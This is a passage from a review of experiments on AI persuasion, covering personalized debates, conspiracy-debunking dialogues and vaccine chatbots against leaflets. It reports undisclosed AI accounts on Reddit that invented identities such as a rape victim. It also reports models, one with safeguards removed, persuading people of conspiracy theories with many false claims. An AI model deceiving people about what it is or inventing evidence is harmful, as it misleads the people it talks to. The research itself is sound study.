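Other researchers have often treated this result as firmer than it is. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) described GPT-4 with personal information as significantly better than all the other conditions. That matched the draft available then, which reported the same p-value of 0.04. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, call personalization "a decisive factor" and treat the 81.2% as confirming the size of its effect. In planning their own experiment, they described the figure as the increase in the probability of persuasion due to personalization. This mistakes odds for probability and attributes the whole gap between GPT-4 and a human to the profile. In their experiment, texts personalized by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than a neutral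 text did.

Salvi and colleagues sorted their topics into three groups by how strongly people felt about them, and GPT-4's advantage with the profile was not significant in the strongest group. *Personalized to Persuade* cites this as evidence that personalization does not work on strongly held opinions. This misreads the result, because the estimate for that group was still 64.2% higher odds, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%. With only a third of the data, the interval is too wide to distinguish a weaker effect from an equally strong one.

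### Single messages and conversations on immigration and schools

Lisa Argyle and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two larger experiments in May 2024, each with control conditions. One concerned immigration (1,862 participants) and the other the place of teachers' personal social and political views in the classroom (1,819 participants). GPT-4 tried to move each participant away from their starting position in one of four ways:

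- a single generic message
- a single message targeted with information from the start of the survey
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counseling in which the interviewer draws out a person's own reasons for change

Argyle and colleagues expected the effects to grow in that order. All four approaches moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither targeting nor conversation clearly improved on the generic message.

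This is better evidence than the debates provide that a persuader can do well without a profile, because it measures effects against a control group. It is weaker evidence that a profile adds nothing. The researchers estimated that the experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 percentage points or more. If a profile raised an effect from 3 points to 4.5, the gain would be very valuable to a campaign, but these experiments would probably have missed it. The targeted condition was also a single message, as in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, so it doesn't show what a profile adds to a conversation.

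Targeting may have made so little difference because GPT-4 used what it knew about people to change the presentation while keeping more or less the same argument. Argyle and colleagues used software to compare everything GPT-4 wrote, and the targeted messages formed a separate cluster from the generic ones. But when a newer model, GPT-4o, reduced each participant's messages to one sentence stating the core argument, the summaries overlapped heavily. Argyle and colleagues considered this a strength, since it separated customization from the quality of the argument. But choosing a different argument for each person is the most obvious way for a profile to help, and GPT-4 seems to have done little of it.

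In the motivational interviews, GPT-4 offered no new facts or arguments and worked only with what participants brought up, yet it moved opinion about as much as the other approaches did. This is hard to explain if persuasion works mostly by supplying information. Careful questions may be able to replace facts, at least for effects of this size.

*Tailored Truths* (2025), a much smaller test of personalized debate, found less support for using profiles. An AI given personal information moved opinions by 0.479 scale points, compared with 0.782 for one given simple instructions. The study had only 33 participants and 198 interactions, so this gap is weak evidence that personalization makes an AI less persuasive. The most persuasive version combined personalization with fabricated statistics and moved opinions by 1.146 points.

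### The Reddit experiment

Participants on Prolific know that researchers are watching them. A team at the University of Zurich tried to avoid this problem on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team's AI-run accounts replied to 1,061 posts without disclosing that they were run by AI.

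*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's short unpublished summary, describes three kinds of reply, which the researchers randomly assigned to posts. Generic replies were based only on the post. For personalized replies, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model the team had trained on past replies that won deltas. For every reply, the system generated 16 candidates, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.

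| Type of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| In the forum's style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human replies | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The personalized replies did about one point better than the generic ones. If the three groups were of roughly equal size, with about 160 posts each, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points either way. The experiment found no sign of a large benefit from the profile, but it had too few posts to detect a small one. The profiles were also a model's guesses, some of which were presumably wrong.

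The researchers decided not to publish the full study after the forum's moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the main objection, that the forum's users had not consented to take part. The university stood by its ethics approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. The accounts hid that they were automated, and according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, they at times claimed to be a rape victim or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

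Those invented identities are one reason to distrust the comparison with humans, since honest users cannot choose whichever life story best suits an argument. The human replies were also not randomly assigned. The comparison between generic and personalized replies is sounder, but it has a serious gap because the team dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts, which their posters or others had since deleted. If the kind of reply affected whether a post survived, the remaining posts no longer made a fair comparison. The numbers are also hard to check. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts earned 137 deltas, about twice as many as the reported rates imply for the 478 posts in the analysis. Replies to deleted posts may account for the rest. Without peer review or a full report, the experiment can at most suggest that a guessed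 profile did not greatly change the results.

### Jobs, hobbies and heartbeats

Two experiments from 2026 gave the AI a different kind of information. *Personalized to Persuade*, by Mert Yazan and colleagues, used people's work, studies and hobbies, and tested an assistant built on GPT-5.4, a much newer model than GPT-4. The 407 British participants read about an invented city planning a flood barrier, for which experts recommended setting money aside to cover the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve that budget, rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, and then questioned the assistant, which argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

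The assistant used the same prepared counterarguments with everyone. For half of the participants, it explained them through the person's background, with analogies from their job or hobby. The researchers also made its tone either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis. The neutral assistant that didn't use personal background was the most persuasive. Participants lost about 7 points less confidence in the experts when the assistant added only personal background or only warmth. The assistant with both did about as well as the one with neither.

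When the neutral assistant referred to people's background, they found it warmer but were less persuaded by it. Neither the background references nor the assistant's warmth changed how much people trusted it or what they finally decided. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. All participants talked to some version of the assistant, so it is unknown how many would have changed their minds without it.

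Yazan and colleagues offer dilution as one explanation. The personalized answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words contained no information about flood risk. But the experiment tested a narrow use of personal information. The assistant could phrase an argument in gardening terms for a gardener, but it could not choose a different argument.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Xiaoyan Wei and colleagues had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the person had chosen. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received a summary of the heart-rate and pupil data after every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the data. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

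Before participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Over all four conversations, their attitudes shifted 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position when it had the signals (interval 0.06 to 1.07). That is about 9.5 pp on a seven-point scale, a very large gain from a few numbers about someone's pulse and pupils. Participants moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. After they learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but there was no matching drop in how far their opinions moved.

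The study had 24 participants, recruited through a university, so an estimate this large could easily shrink in a bigger study. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the signals, because the chatbot without sensing lacked both the signals and the instructions to read and adapt to the person. With sensing, the chatbot asked fewer questions (68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without), so it may have persuaded people by being more assertive rather than by responding to their heart signals.

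In a pilot test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all of the replies when the model had both signals and instructions, but in only 15% of judgments when it had the instructions alone. The signals clearly changed what the model wrote. However, Wei and colleagues did not test whether it read emotions correctly, so the signals may not have given it any accurate information about the person. A further condition could settle this by giving the chatbot the same instructions with somebody else's heartbeat, much as Caffier and colleagues gave their writers false profiles.

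## Conspiracy dialogues that answer the believer's own reasons

You can learn little about why a person holds an opinion from their hobbies or heart rate. In experiments on conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful plotters, researchers have given the AI something more relevant, the participants' stated reasons, which are like Ruth's remark that wind turbines kill birds. Participants write down a theory they believe and their evidence for it, and the AI reads this before it starts to argue.

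Conspiracy beliefs are also the hardest case for the view that knowing people's stated reasons is enough to persuade them, because according to the best-known psychological explanation, the evidence believers offer is not what keeps them believing.

### Psychological needs or unanswered evidence

Many psychologists hold that people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy needs, such as the need for control, certainty, security or a sense of being unique. A man who loses his job in a financial crash may find a plot by bankers easier to live with than an accident, and giving up the belief would take that comfort away. Loyalty to fellow believers can also make a belief hard to give up. Psychologists call the result motivated reasoning, in which people accept evidence that suits them and ignore the rest.

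If this is right, a persuader who answers the man's claims about bankers is wasting his time. The persuader would have to find out what need the belief meets for the man and address that, which requires knowing motives the man may never have mentioned and may not recognize in himself.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest a different explanation in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, September 2024), which is that believers have seldom heard a good answer to their own evidence. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong, and can overwhelm a skeptic with details. Two believers in the same theory may also rely on quite different evidence, so a standard rebuttal misses what convinced either of them. A language model can draw on a broad range of facts to answer whatever a particular believer brings up.

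Ruth talks about birds, but she is really angry with the council. A psychologist who thinks her anger drives her opposition would expect good figures about birds not to change her mind, while Costello and colleagues would expect them to reduce her opposition somewhat.

### The 2024 trial, step by step

Their first study ran as follows.

1. Participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. They then described, in their own words, a theory they believed, together with the evidence or experiences that supported it.
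2. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into a short statement. Participants rated that statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
3. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the believers to a conversation with the AI about their theory. The other 40% had a similar conversation about a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.
4. GPT-4 Turbo received the participant's full text and rating, with instructions to "very effectively persuade" the person out of the belief. The text served as the opening message, so the AI could deal with the person's evidence from its first reply.
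5. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the same statement again. The researchers contacted them again after ten days and after two months.

The first study surveyed 1,055 Americans and kept the 72.2% who described a real conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above. The second surveyed 2,286 Americans and changed the procedure slightly. Participants no longer rated the 15 theories beforehand, in case seeing the list had given them ideas, and they could not paste text, in case some were using a chatbot to write their answers.

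| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fall in belief compared with the control group | 16.8 pp | 12.3 pp |
| 95% confidence interval | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Relative fall after talking about the theory | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Relative fall after talking about a neutral topic | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The widely reported "20%" is a relative fall, so someone who drops 16 points, from 80 to 64, has fallen by 20%. These effects are several times larger than the 2.5 to 4 points that GPT-4 achieved on immigration and schools. The comparison is loose, because people who start near the top of a scale have more room to fall, and a claim about who shot a president is easier to check than an opinion about immigration.

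Despite the 20% fall in belief, nearly three in four people who discussed their theory with the AI in the first study still thought it at least as likely to be true as false. The other 27.4% ended with belief ratings below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

The control group also spent several minutes with an attentive AI, so attention alone cannot explain the difference. Participants rated a summary the AI had written, which could have affected the results, so Costello and colleagues also looked at 303 people whose theory closely resembled one of the 15 on the standard list, using the ratings from that list instead. The effect was 12.0 points in this group and 11.0 points in an additional sample from a survey company whose respondents pay less attention.

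In the first study, belief had not risen detectably after ten days or two months. About 14% of participants did not answer the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

### The correction of 2026

In June 2026, *Science* attached an editorial expression of concern to the article. Journals use these notices to alert readers while they examine a problem. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the three researchers had learned of inconsistencies that made some of the published values hard to reproduce. They investigated and found that the article and the analysis code applied the screening rules differently. An error in merging code had also added extra rows to the public dataset.

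In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to the study's public archive, *Data from* (2024). Under the corrected screening, 748 believers qualified in the first study and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 50 lacked one of the two ratings, so the main analyses now cover 2,044, about 7% fewer than the 2,190 in the original article. The average fall in belief is still about 20%.

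The 16.8 and 12.3 points above are from 2024, and the correction may have changed them slightly. The researchers told *Science* that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also reports, in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

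### What remains of the needs-based theory

The trial found larger effects than we would expect if psychological needs made believers immune to evidence. The AI lowered belief in all but one of the 12 most common types of theory, including claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election (10.6 points) and theories about COVID-19 (11.8 points). Belief also fell by 9.1 points among people who endorsed nearly all of the 15 theories on the standard list.

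The trial gives some support to a weaker version of the theory, that needs make evidence less effective. The more important participants considered a conspiracy theory to their worldview, the less their belief changed. Among those who gave it the highest importance, belief changed by 5.8 points, less than half the average, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. People who have built a worldview around a plot may well have motives that facts only partly address, but they may also have more evidence for the AI to work through in three rounds.

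The psychologist Robbie Sutton has replied that the longings beneath a conspiracy belief remain after an AI has refuted it. Costello and colleagues did not measure whether anyone felt more secure or in control after the conversation, so their trial cannot show that he is wrong. But if those longings governed what people believe, one would expect believers to return to the old theory or adopt a new one that satisfied the same longings. They did not return to the old theory within two months. They also did not turn to other well-known theories, since their average belief in the 15 on the list fell by 3.1 points right after the conversation, although the AI had discussed only one theory with each person.

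A longing can evidently persist for at least two months after a particular belief is gone without bringing the belief back. Someone who wants to help the man who lost his job should still care about the longing, but a persuader who wants only to change his opinion about bankers can apparently do so without addressing it.

### Taking away the facts

The trial compared a complete treatment with none, so it could not identify which part of the conversation mattered. In a follow-up, *Just the facts*, 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. In some versions, participants learned that the AI was trying to change their minds, or had to debate it. In others, the AI kept its answers short, or offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect persisted despite all of these changes.

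The effect disappeared in one version, in which the AI had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 160 people. If answers varied as much as in the 2024 trial, the margin of error for each group is roughly 3 points. An effect of 12 or 16 points would have been obvious, but one of 2 or 3 points could have gone unnoticed. The result may therefore be compatible with the motivational interviews of Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-4 moved opinions by a few points without offering new facts.

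The researchers also examined which tactics accompanied larger changes of mind, and only reasoning explained a statistically significant part of the effect. People who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach. These results are weaker evidence than the comparison between versions because the researchers did not randomly assign how much reasoning each conversation contained. People are also poor judges of why they changed their minds, and few would tell a researcher that flattery had persuaded them.

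*Just the facts* concludes that the dialogues work mainly through factual, targeted counterarguments that address people's specific reasons. The experiment supports the claim that facts matter, since removing them removed the effect, but it gives much less support to the claim that targeting matters. The paper describes changes to what participants knew about the AI's purpose, how the AI presented its case and whether it could use evidence, but none that withheld the person's stated reasons from the AI. The design therefore cannot separate the effect of facts that answer a particular person from the effect of facts that would answer anyone who believed the theory.

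A better test would give one AI the person's own reasons, a second AI only the name of the theory, and a third AI the reasons of a different believer in the same theory. If the first AI persuaded people more than the others did, the difference would show how much it helps to know why a particular person believes. People talking to the second AI could still type their reasons during the conversation, so the test would also need a version where the AI could not read the replies. Trials that give one group a sheet of facts, such as the one in New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, come closer to this.

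### How much believers' reasons differ

Targeting could matter only if believers in the same theory give different reasons. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues measured how much those reasons differ. As in the 2024 trial, participants described their belief and the evidence for it. The participants were 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six theories about Jews.

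Of these people, 112 wrote about the "Great Replacement", the conspiracy theory that Jews are plotting to replace white populations. Rabb and colleagues listed the 35 claims that people made most often in its support. Only one of the 35 came from more than twenty people, while eight came from two people each and ten from one person each. Of all the claims supporting the theory, 60% came from only one person each, compared with 31% to 53% for the other five theories.

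A leaflet rebutting one claim about the Great Replacement would therefore usually have addressed the evidence of a small minority. Unless it rebutted the most popular claim, it would have answered at most 20 of the 112. This fits the idea that standard rebuttals fail because they don't address the believer's own evidence.

However, variety among reasons does not prove that a persuader needs to know them, because believers with dozens of different reasons may all respond best to the same strong fact. Someone who believes that Jewish employees stayed home from the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001 might cite a cousin's story, a website or a television report, but the names of the Jewish victims would count against all three. The amount of variety also depends on how finely the researchers divide claims, because two people who express the same worry in different terms can count as making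 two claims.

Rabb and colleagues then randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the belief in one and discussed working from home in another. In the third, participants only read a warning that researchers had identified their belief as a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments. The dialogue against the belief lowered it by 13.1 points more than the conversation about working from home, and by 9.3 points more than the warning. The warning therefore lowered belief by about 4 points more than the conversation about working from home.

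An old doubt about such experiments is that people change their answers to please the researcher. The warning group helps address this doubt, because participants who read that a belief is antisemitic and dangerous know which answer the researcher would prefer. If wanting to please the researcher explained the results, the warning should have worked about as well as the dialogue.

These theories are a hard test of whether facts can persuade, because prejudice may motivate people to believe them. The dialogue was less effective for people with the strongest antisemitic beliefs, which again fits the weaker version of the needs-based theory. It did not change the average rating of Jews across all participants. But among the 266 participants who had rated Jews unfavorably at the start, it raised the rating by 7.3 points compared with the control group, even though the AI was instructed to debunk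 a theory, not to reduce prejudice. Part of their hostility may have rested on the false belief, though hostility may also have encouraged the belief.

The effect faded more than it had in 2024. About a month later, 896 of the 1,224 participants returned. Average belief in the dialogue group was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 right after it and 70.3 a month later, so people kept 80% of their change. But the control group's belief also fell over that time. The researchers had selected people who gave high ratings, and some of those ratings were high by chance and fell when people answered again. After adjusting for this, about 49% of the original effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues found a decline of similar size for political opinions.

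### When people think the AI is a human expert

Believers may have listened because they were talking to a machine. An AI belongs to no political party and does not sneer, and a believer may lose less face by conceding a point to it. If so, the results would depend more on the messenger than on the evidence.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a test with 955 participants. Each person described a conspiracy belief, or another belief with little evidence, and an AI argued against it with facts. The researchers randomly varied whether participants were told they were talking to an AI tool or a human expert, and whether the AI wrote in a humanlike conversational tone. Confidence in the beliefs fell in every condition, and the conditions did not differ significantly.

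The messenger's label therefore seems to matter little. In the 2024 trial, people who trusted AI more did change their beliefs more, but the trial did not randomly assign that trust, and trusting people may be easier to convince. The experiment does not show that a real expert would do as well, because an AI wrote every argument. An expert would need to know within seconds what is wrong with a stranger's favorite evidence about the moon landing, then do the same for the next stranger and a completely different theory.

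A humanlike tone produced no gain, which is also evidence about believers' needs. If they were looking for company or for someone to take them seriously, a warmer partner should have changed more minds. The experiment was large enough to detect a big advantage from a humanlike tone, but perhaps not one of a point or two.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

All of these conversations moved people toward the truth. If evidence works because it is true, it should be harder for an AI to persuade people of a false theory than to talk them out of one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

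In this study, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, described it briefly and rated it. The average rating in the first experiment was 55. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to an AI instructed to argue for or against the theory. Starting with undecided people made the two directions comparable, since committed believers and committed skeptics differ in many other ways. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

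The first three experiments used GPT-4o, in one case after the researchers had removed nearly all of its safeguards. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards, and its instructions allowed them to invent evidence.

| AI and its instructions | Change when it argued for the theory (pp) | Change when it argued against the theory (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
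| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The figures are changes in people's ratings from before the conversation to after it, because the study had no control group. The researchers relied instead on earlier experiments, in which people who chatted about something else barely changed their ratings.

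Without safeguards, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading a false theory as at refuting one (13.6 versus 12.1, a gap that could easily be chance). It made an average of about 13 checkable claims per conversation that bore directly on the theory. When it argued for the theory, about a quarter of its supporting claims were clearly false. Participants could not tell, and they rated the AI that promoted a theory as having better arguments and more new information than the AI that argued against one. The higher rating for new information is understandable, since most people have heard that vapor trails are condensation and fewer have heard detailed arguments that they are not.

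Refutations did produce large changes in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points in that direction, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When a second AI corrected the first AI's false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the experiment.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the upward effect by about two-thirds, from 13.6 points without safeguards to 4.6. The downward effect stayed about the same. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was told to promote the theory, it did not do so, often because it began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those participants became more skeptical by 14.4 points on average. In the remaining conversations, it argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard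 version's effect. By this arithmetic, the weaker arguments account for somewhat more of the loss than the failures to comply, although Costello and colleagues emphasize the failures.

In the most accurate quarter of the conversations, GPT-4o still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third, because accurate statements can mislead. An AI can truthfully mention that the American government once ran secret experiments on its citizens and leave the listener to conclude that the government still does.

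GPT-5.2, a newer model, complied with the instruction to promote a theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14.0 points among people it was supposed to convince. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always complied, and when they did, between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. The difference came from how the developers had built their models, and nothing about the listeners would have protected them from being misled.

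The conversations shifted people's private beliefs toward a theory more easily than their willingness to post in its favor. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would publish a post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that share rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 8.5 with Grok 4 and 4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, though all three increases could be due to chance. People may be less willing to repeat a dubious claim when their reputation is at stake.

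These results make it less likely that an AI must answer a person's own reasons in order to persuade them. An AI refuting a belief has to address whatever supports it, but an AI promoting a theory to someone who is unsure mostly has to supply new reasons, and it moved people just as far. Both results fit the simpler explanation that people respond to a large number of relevant claims that sound like facts. Claim density, the number of checkable claims per conversation, is therefore a natural thing to measure, and the British experiments on political persuasion measured it.

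Costello and colleagues also looked for traits that predicted whose beliefs would move. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, and frequent users of AI moved less. More educated people were slightly more resistant, and women moved somewhat further when the AI argued against a theory. Political identification, religiosity, race and age did not reliably predict movement. A persuader who had these typical profile details would not have learned much about whom to approach. The details could still help the persuader choose between arguments, but the researchers did not test this.

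### What the AI knew about the believer

In the dialogues against conspiracy theories, the AI knew what the believer had chosen to tell it. Nobody gave it a diagnosis of the person's needs, and its instructions directed it to the evidence. It could still have guessed that a participant who wrote bitterly about a bankruptcy wanted someone to blame, and the researchers could not look inside GPT-4 Turbo to check. But the successful conversations showed little sign of such guesses. The AI's reasoning explained the effect, an AI without facts had no detectable effect, and participants said the evidence had convinced them.

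This knowledge is modest, and one open question was enough to get it. The researchers also gave the AI the same instructions for every participant, so the effect belongs mostly to the formula's generic term, as it does for any plan that begins by asking. A campaigner who asks every villager "What bothers you about the wind farm?" and has a good answer to each complaint needs to know a lot about wind farms but very little about an individual villager like Ruth.

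The persuader does need the believer to answer, though. The researchers paid their participants, who wrote down their evidence because the survey asked for it. Rabb and colleagues think the main obstacle to using such chatbots outside the laboratory is getting believers to talk to them, and they worry that believers will see the chatbot as part of the plot. If a person gives a reason that isn't their real one, or says only that everybody knows the moon landing was staged, the AI would know which theory they believe but have none of their actual evidence to refute.

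## A tailored conversation against a leaflet of facts

A leaflet can be written without hearing from its readers, whereas the AI in the conspiracy dialogues needed believers to explain their views. Most of those trials compared a tailored dialogue with a chat about an unrelated topic, such as pets, so any advantage may come entirely from the facts in the dialogue. If so, a campaigner could do just as well by printing the same facts and sending them to every household.

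The fair comparison for a tailored dialogue is therefore a leaflet that gives everyone the same kind of facts as the dialogue. Any difference in their effects comes from answering people individually and from whatever else distinguishes a conversation from a leaflet.

### Conspiracy theories in the days after a shooting

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, compared dialogues with fact sheets when few facts were available. Their first experiment began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania in July 2024. The second began six days after another gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah in September 2025. The results cover the participants who at least suspected a conspiracy, 472 of 789 American adults in the first experiment and 1,042 of 1,982 in the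 second.

Participants described and rated their own theory, much as in the 2024 conspiracy trial. Half then talked for at least five rounds with Google's Gemini, which argued against conspiracy theories about the shooting. A quarter debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions. The other quarter read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information and references to news reports.

The table shows how much more belief fell after the dialogue than in each of the other two groups. Cohen's d is that difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings vary.

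| Belief | Event | Dialogue compared with unrelated chat | Dialogue compared with fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own theory | Trump | 7.0 points (d = 0.38) | 5.6 points (d = 0.32) |
| The participant's own theory | Kirk | 7.5 points (d = 0.37) | 6.5 points (d = 0.35) |
| "There is a cover-up or conspiracy" | Trump | 7.0 points (d = 0.27) | 3.2 points (d = 0.12) |
| "There is a cover-up or conspiracy" | Kirk | 7.5 points (d = 0.29) | 5.9 points (d = 0.24) |

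All of these gaps except the 3.2-point one are statistically significant. An earlier draft of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, which covered only the Trump attack, gave a single d of 0.38 for both comparisons in its abstract. The separate figures show the dialogue's lead over the fact sheet was slightly smaller.

By subtraction, the fact sheets lowered belief in people's own theories by only 1.0 to 1.4 points more than a chat about pets did. The effect may have been this small because the sheets were poor arguments. Neither sheet mentioned the popular claim that the shooting was staged. The sheet on Kirk's death covered where the police had arrested the suspect and what he had engraved on his ammunition, but not why a plot was unlikely. It also included the facts that the suspect was not cooperating and that his ideology remained uncertain,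 which a suspicious reader might take as support for a plot.

In the Kirk experiment, Gemini's instructions contained almost the same text as the fact sheet and allowed it to check facts on the web. Its advantage therefore came mostly from how it used the facts, such as choosing among them, arguing from them and replying to objections. In the Trump experiment, its instructions also listed claims that investigators had already refuted, including the claim that the event was staged, so Gemini had better material than the people who read the fact sheet. Neither experiment included a leaflet that argued against the most common theories, which would have been a stronger generic alternative to the conversation.

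Some of Gemini's arguments could have gone into such a leaflet unchanged. Costello and colleagues used a language model to sort the AI's sentences by strategy. The dialogues about the Trump attack relied less on facts and reasoning than those about older conspiracy theories, and more on credible sources, questions that prompt reflection, and reminders of how much was still unknown. Advice to wait until investigators know more is sound for believers in any theory about a recent event, whatever their reasons.

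People also dropped out unevenly. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the dialogue about the attack early, while nobody left the fact sheet. Costello and colleagues counted those who left as not having changed their minds. Under the least favorable assumptions about who left, the dialogue's lead over the fact sheet in that experiment could be zero. In the Kirk experiment, whose main analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the lead remained under the same assumptions. It also remained when they removed the 34 conversations in which Gemini wrongly claimed that nobody had murdered Kirk.

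One to two months later, researchers surveyed participants about new events. After a second attempt on Trump's life, the dialogue group's odds of believing that only a powerful few would learn the truth were about half those of the other participants. A similar survey after the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church. Both comparisons grouped the fact-sheet readers with the people who had discussed pets, so they do not show whether the dialogue's advantage over a fact sheet lasts.

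### Vaccine chatbots against public-health leaflets

Public health already has official leaflets, so a chatbot is worth adopting only if it improves on them. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," a member of one research team says in Scheffler's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*.

In *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (2025), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues recruited 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were reluctant to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that causes several cancers. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating at 28 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to no message, official material of about 600 words, or one of two chatbots instructed to persuade them. One chatbot used the model's default style, with long answers and bullet points, and the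 other wrote short, conversational replies. Parents had to spend at least three minutes with the official material or the chatbot.

Compared with no message, the leaflet raised parents' intention to vaccinate by about 12 points, the default chatbot by 10.3 and the conversational chatbot by 7.1. The leaflet's effect was statistically significantly larger than the conversational chatbot's, but not the default chatbot's. The chatbots' effects were no longer detectable at 15 days, while the leaflet's was still 7.4 points at 45 days. No group reported vaccinating more children than the others.

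The team has since published a larger version of the trial as *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*. According to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), it covered 1,297 parents, and its results were slightly more favorable to the chatbots because the conversational one still beat no message after 15 days. The leaflet again had the largest immediate effect and the only effect that remained after 45 days.

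The chatbots had little information for tailoring their arguments, because parents typed only 67 words on average. The chatbots replied with about 620 words, roughly the length of the leaflet. Even when a parent typed a worry, it might have added little, since the leaflet's writers could have guessed a common one such as "I worry about side effects."

A much larger trial found a small and uncertain advantage for dialogue. In October 2025, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* recruited 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. Each participant talked with GPT-4 Turbo about the HPV vaccine, read a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or talked with the AI about something else.

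| Gain in intention to vaccinate, compared with unrelated chat | Sons | Daughters |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 9.7 points | 7.7 points |
| CDC brochure | 8.0 points | 5.5 points |

The dialogue's lead of about two points over the brochure was not statistically significant. The reported p-values imply that the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about one point for the brochure to a lead of about five for the dialogue. The dialogue did produce more gains of over 30 points, but the researchers looked for this only after seeing the data. If this difference is real, a few people may have worries that only a conversation can answer, while the brochure is enough for most.

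The vaccine leaflets may have done so much better than the fact sheets did after the shootings because parents who hesitate over the same vaccine probably share many of the same worries, and a health agency can answer those in two pages. Rabb and colleagues found that believers in the same conspiracy theory often have very different reasons for believing it. The vaccine leaflets also made a case for a decision, while the fact sheets mostly summarized the news.

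### The same material as an article and as a chat

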